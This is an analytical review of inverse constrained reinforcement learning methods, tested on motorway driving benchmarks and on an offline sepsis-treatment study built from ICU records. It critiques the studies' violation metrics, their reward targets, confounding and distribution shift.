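Liu and colleagues compared four methods. GACL adds a learned penalty to the reward. BC2L trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's trips from the learner's and uses that classifier as a constraint. The other two are VICRL, which learns a distribution over constraints, and the maximum-entropy ICRL of Malik and colleagues. The table gives the share of trips with at least one violation and the average reward counted as earned without a violation.

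| Method | Trips that broke the speed limit | Reward | Trips that broke the distance limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19 | 19% | −17 |
| BC2L | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum-entropy ICRL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

GACL had the fewest violations, but its car left the road far more often than the other methods' cars. A car that has left the road has less time to speed or tailgate, so GACL's low violation rate isn't evidence of a good constraint. Among the other three methods, VICRL broke each limit least often. Their rewards are hard to rank because each has a standard deviation of about 11. When the experimenters imposed both limits together, rewards fell considerably and violation rates stayed about the same.

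These figures don't show whether any method found the right feature or threshold. A method could keep the car below 40 m/s by forbidding something that usually accompanies high speed. In the same paper's grid tests, three of the four methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but in most settings the constraints they recovered were larger than the true ones. Policies can also break a correct constraint, because the training algorithm doesn't guarantee compliance. A violation rate of 24% could therefore reflect errors in the constraint, errors in the driving, or both.

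### Two later methods on the same road

Baert and colleagues tested a version of ICRL based on causal entropy, which is meant for actions with uncertain effects. It models a driver who chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far. As in the linear version of maximum-entropy ICRL, the cost is a weighted sum of features, but the weights cannot be negative. A neural network computes the features from the measurements, eight of them for the speed limit and ten for the distance limit. An engineer could read the weights but would still have to work out what each feature means.

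They report that their method outperformed GACL, maximum-entropy ICRL and VICRL by a large margin on both motorway tasks, and attribute this to the unpredictable traffic. They had only 50 demonstrations for speed and 20 for distance. The results are shown as curves without exact figures, and they aren't comparable with the table above because the two papers measure violations differently.

Baert and colleagues define the violation rate as the fraction of time steps with a violation, and they end a test trip at its first violation. If this definition is taken literally, a trip that starts above the limit has a rate of 100%, and a trip that first breaks the limit at step 500 has a rate of 0.2%. If every trip first broke the limit at step 500, the average rate would be 0.2%, but the measure in the table would be 100%.

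Subramanian and colleagues ran their confidence-aware method on the same two tasks, with the required confidence set to 70%. It had fewer violations and higher rewards than the four methods in the table. They also report their motorway results as curves, and they don't compare their method with the causal-entropy method, so the two papers don't show which of the newer methods is better.

All these methods trained their policies by driving in the simulator rather than from a fixed log. When a policy strayed from the demonstrations, training could correct it using data on where it went.

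### Learning from intensive-care records

A hospital can't let a learner experiment on patients. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) learned a constraint and a policy entirely from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive-care records. Their main task was treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They used 14,313 patients for training and 6,275 for validation.

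Each patient's record covers up to the first 72 hours, divided into four-hour windows. The state consists of 48 measurements, including blood pressure, laboratory results and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. The actions are the amount of intravenous fluid and the highest dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is higher when the SOFA score is low or falling. A second task concerns a ventilator's pressure and oxygen settings.

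Fang and colleagues call their constraint model the Constraint Transformer. A neural network reads the patient's history and gives each window t a cost cₜ and a weight wₜ. The cost of the whole trajectory is

C(τ) = Σ wₜcₜ.

This has the form of a weighted sum, but the weights apply to moments in time and vary between patients. The network doesn't produce a fixed weight for blood pressure or dose that a doctor could check, so this isn't a linear safety constraint in the sense used in earlier sections.

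The records contain no examples marked as unsafe, so the method makes its own:

1. Train a model on the records to predict the doctors' next treatment and the patient's next state.
2. Start from a real patient's state and have the model generate a course of treatment with a very high total reward.
3. Train the Constraint Transformer to give these generated courses a high cost and the doctors' recorded courses a low one.
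4. Use an offline algorithm to train a policy on the records under the learned cost.

Like ICSDICE, the method treats a reward well above the experts' as a sign of a broken rule. This makes sense on a motorway, where speeding gets a driver to the destination sooner. But in the sepsis task, a high reward means the patient's organs recover, which doesn't break any rule. The model may reach a high total simply by predicting an unusually healthy patient.

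The targets can also be impossible to reach. The reward per window is −0.25 tanh(SOFA − 6) minus 0.2 times the change in SOFA. Over the 18 windows in 72 hours, the first part can add at most 4.5 and the second at most 4.8, so no patient's total reward can exceed 9.3. Fang and colleagues tried targets of 1, 5, 10, 40 and 50. The last three are above this limit, so the model had to extrapolate beyond anything the records could contain. The quality of the resulting policies hardly changed with the target.

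### Did the policy become safer?

Fang and colleagues count vasopressor treatment as unsafe if the dose exceeds 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, or if it changes by more than 0.75 between windows. They also report results for a stricter cut-off of 0.9. Typical doses are between 0.1 and 0.2.

| Policy | Doses above 0.75 | Changes above 0.75 | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
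| Doctors | 2.27% | 2.45% | not given |
| DDPG, without a constraint | 7.44% | 21.00% | not given |
| CDT with a hand-written cost | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| CDT with the learned cost | 0% | 0% | 0.11 |

DDPG is a standard learning algorithm that others had applied to sepsis, and CDT is an offline algorithm for learning under constraints. With the learned cost, CDT recommended no unsafe doses by this definition. It also recommended none with the hand-written cost, but only because it almost never recommended the drug at all. Fang and colleagues rightly call this too conservative.

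A highest dose of 0.11 may also be too conservative. It is at the bottom of the typical range, and the doctors gave more than 0.75 in about one window in 44, where the policy would give less than a sixth as much. The definition of unsafe treatment doesn't include giving too little, so a policy can score perfectly while withholding a drug that keeps a patient alive.

The table also conflicts with the method's main assumption. The third training step treats everything the doctors did as safe, but more than 2% of their doses count as unsafe in the test.

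### Do the learned doses match those of the survivors?

No patient received the learned doses, so Fang and colleagues compare them with the doctors' doses. They take equal numbers of patients who survived and who died, rank them by how close the policy's dose is to the doctor's, and calculate the share of survivors in the closer half. If closeness were unrelated to survival, this share would be about 50%. The table gives this share for fluids and vasopressors combined, using four offline algorithms with four costs.

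| Algorithm | No cost | Hand-written cost | Cost written by GPT-4 | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.00% | 49.40% | 50.70% | 56.15% |
| COptiDICE | 51.25% | 53.90% | 54.35% | 54.60% |
| BCQ-Lag | 49.35% | 53.69% | 57.88% | 54.49% |
| CDT | 58.90% | 57.80% | 56.35% | 60.00% |

The learned cost gave a higher share than no cost for all four algorithms, and the highest share of the four costs for three of them. With CDT, it raised the share from 58.90% to 60.00%, a gain of 1.1 percentage points that is smaller than the reported spread of each result. Fang and colleagues emphasise an improvement of 8.85 points, but this is measured from DDPG's 51.15% and so includes the change of algorithm from DDPG to CDT.

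The measure is also a poor guide to good treatment. Suppose doctors gave no vasopressor to 80 of 100 patients who survived and to 40 of 100 who died, because the survivors were less ill. A policy that never gives the drug exactly matches the doctors' decisions for the 120 untreated patients, 67% of whom survived. The policy would score 67% even if the drug had no effect, or if it helped everyone who received it.

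In a similar case from the study's results, CDT with the hand-written cost gave almost no vasopressor but still scored 59.85% on vasopressor doses alone, compared with 51.45% for DDPG. CDT with the learned cost scored 65.20%.

Fang and colleagues also estimated their policy's total reward from the records. The policy ranked best of ten under weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, with an estimate of −3.51. It ranked worst under a doubly robust estimate, which combines importance weights with a learned prediction of reward. Its value there was −3.08, compared with −0.14 for the best policy. On the ventilator task, the weighted importance sampling estimate was 0.86 for their policy and 1.01 for one that always uses the highest settings.

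The learned policy's reported maximum vasopressor dose of 0.11 also can't be on the same scale and describe the same policy as its reported difference from the doctors' doses. The root-mean-square difference was 1.13 for the learned policy and 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. If the learned policy's doses never exceeded 0.11, its difference could be at most 0.32 + 0.11 = 0.43. The two results must use different units or come from different data or versions of the policy.

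### Could illness explain the learned constraint?

Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Strong treatment therefore looks dangerous in any records that don't fully describe how ill the patients were. Even the evidence for the dose limits has this weakness. Fang and colleagues cite 90% mortality at doses above 1, but doctors use such doses when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, so mortality would be high even if the drug helped.

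The Constraint Transformer for sepsis isn't trained with deaths as labels, so the bias is less direct than for the slow drivers in fog. It can still enter through the model that generates treatments. If doctors raise the dose because of signs they see at the bedside but don't record, high doses will precede deterioration in the data, and the model may predict that the doses cause it.

Confounding can also enter when the policy is learned. CDT learns which doses accompany high reward and low cost in the records, and these will often be the doses given to patients who were less ill. That might explain why the highest vasopressor dose it recommended under the hand-written cost was only 0.0011. The dose limit alone can't account for this, because the cost penalises only doses above 1.

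The main evidence for the learned cost is that it rises with mortality, with the SOFA score and with lactate, a blood measurement that is high in severe sepsis. Fang and colleagues conclude that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. But a cost that copied the SOFA score would also rise with mortality, even though it contained no information about treatment. Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally ill patients who received different doses.

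Fang and colleagues address part of the problem by giving the network each patient's history. They show that doctors gave different doses to patients with the same current measurements, and attribute this to what had happened to the patients earlier. History can explain some of the difference, but information missing from the records would produce the same pattern.

The paper also checks whether the cost responds to what it calls hidden variables. The cost rises when mean arterial pressure leaves the normal range and when NEWS2, a warning score based on vital signs, is very high. But the 48 recorded measurements include mean arterial pressure and most of the vital signs behind NEWS2, so the check shows that the network uses recorded information. It doesn't test for missing factors, such as the medical history and other drugs that the paper mentions. The study doesn't use an instrumental variable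 or calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the results.

### Which faults could the tests detect?

| | Motorway benchmark | Hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| True constraint | Known, because the experimenters chose it | Unknown |
| Demonstrators | A program trained under the true limit | Doctors |
| What comes from real records | The surrounding traffic and the starting conditions | Patients' states, treatments and deaths |
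| Was the learned policy run? | Yes, in a simulator | No |

The motorway benchmark can detect some effects of distribution shift, because the experimenters run the learned policy and count how often it breaks a known limit. But training and testing use the same kind of scene and the same reward. To test a larger shift, the experimenters could freeze the learned constraint and train a new policy under it, with a different reward or in denser traffic. Baert and colleagues did this with simulated robots, but not on the motorway. A constraint learned by one robot carried over to a damaged robot and to another with a different goal.

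The hospital study gives only indirect evidence of distribution shift. The policy ranks best on one estimate of total reward and worst on the other, a sign that the records contain little information about the treatments it chooses. Fang and colleagues considered testing treatment policies in simulators, but the ones they found didn't include the expert data their method needs.

Poor coverage is also easier to study on the motorway than in the hospital records. Experimenters could, for instance, remove all demonstrations in dense traffic and see whether violations rise there. The published results don't separate violations by type of scene, so they can't show the effect of removing the scenes that the filter already excluded. In the hospital records, one can count how often doctors chose a treatment in a given state, but one can't check what the constraint gets wrong about treatments they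 never chose.

Neither test can detect a hidden confounder. The motorway demonstrator presumably receives the same measurements as the learner, so it can't act on information the learner lacks. The doctors almost certainly had such information, but nobody can tell how far it distorted the result without the true constraint or a trial of the policy. Experimenters could measure this kind of error on the motorway benchmark if they made the demonstrator keep a longer distance in rain and omitted the rain from the learner's data, because they would have set the limits for both rain and dry weather.
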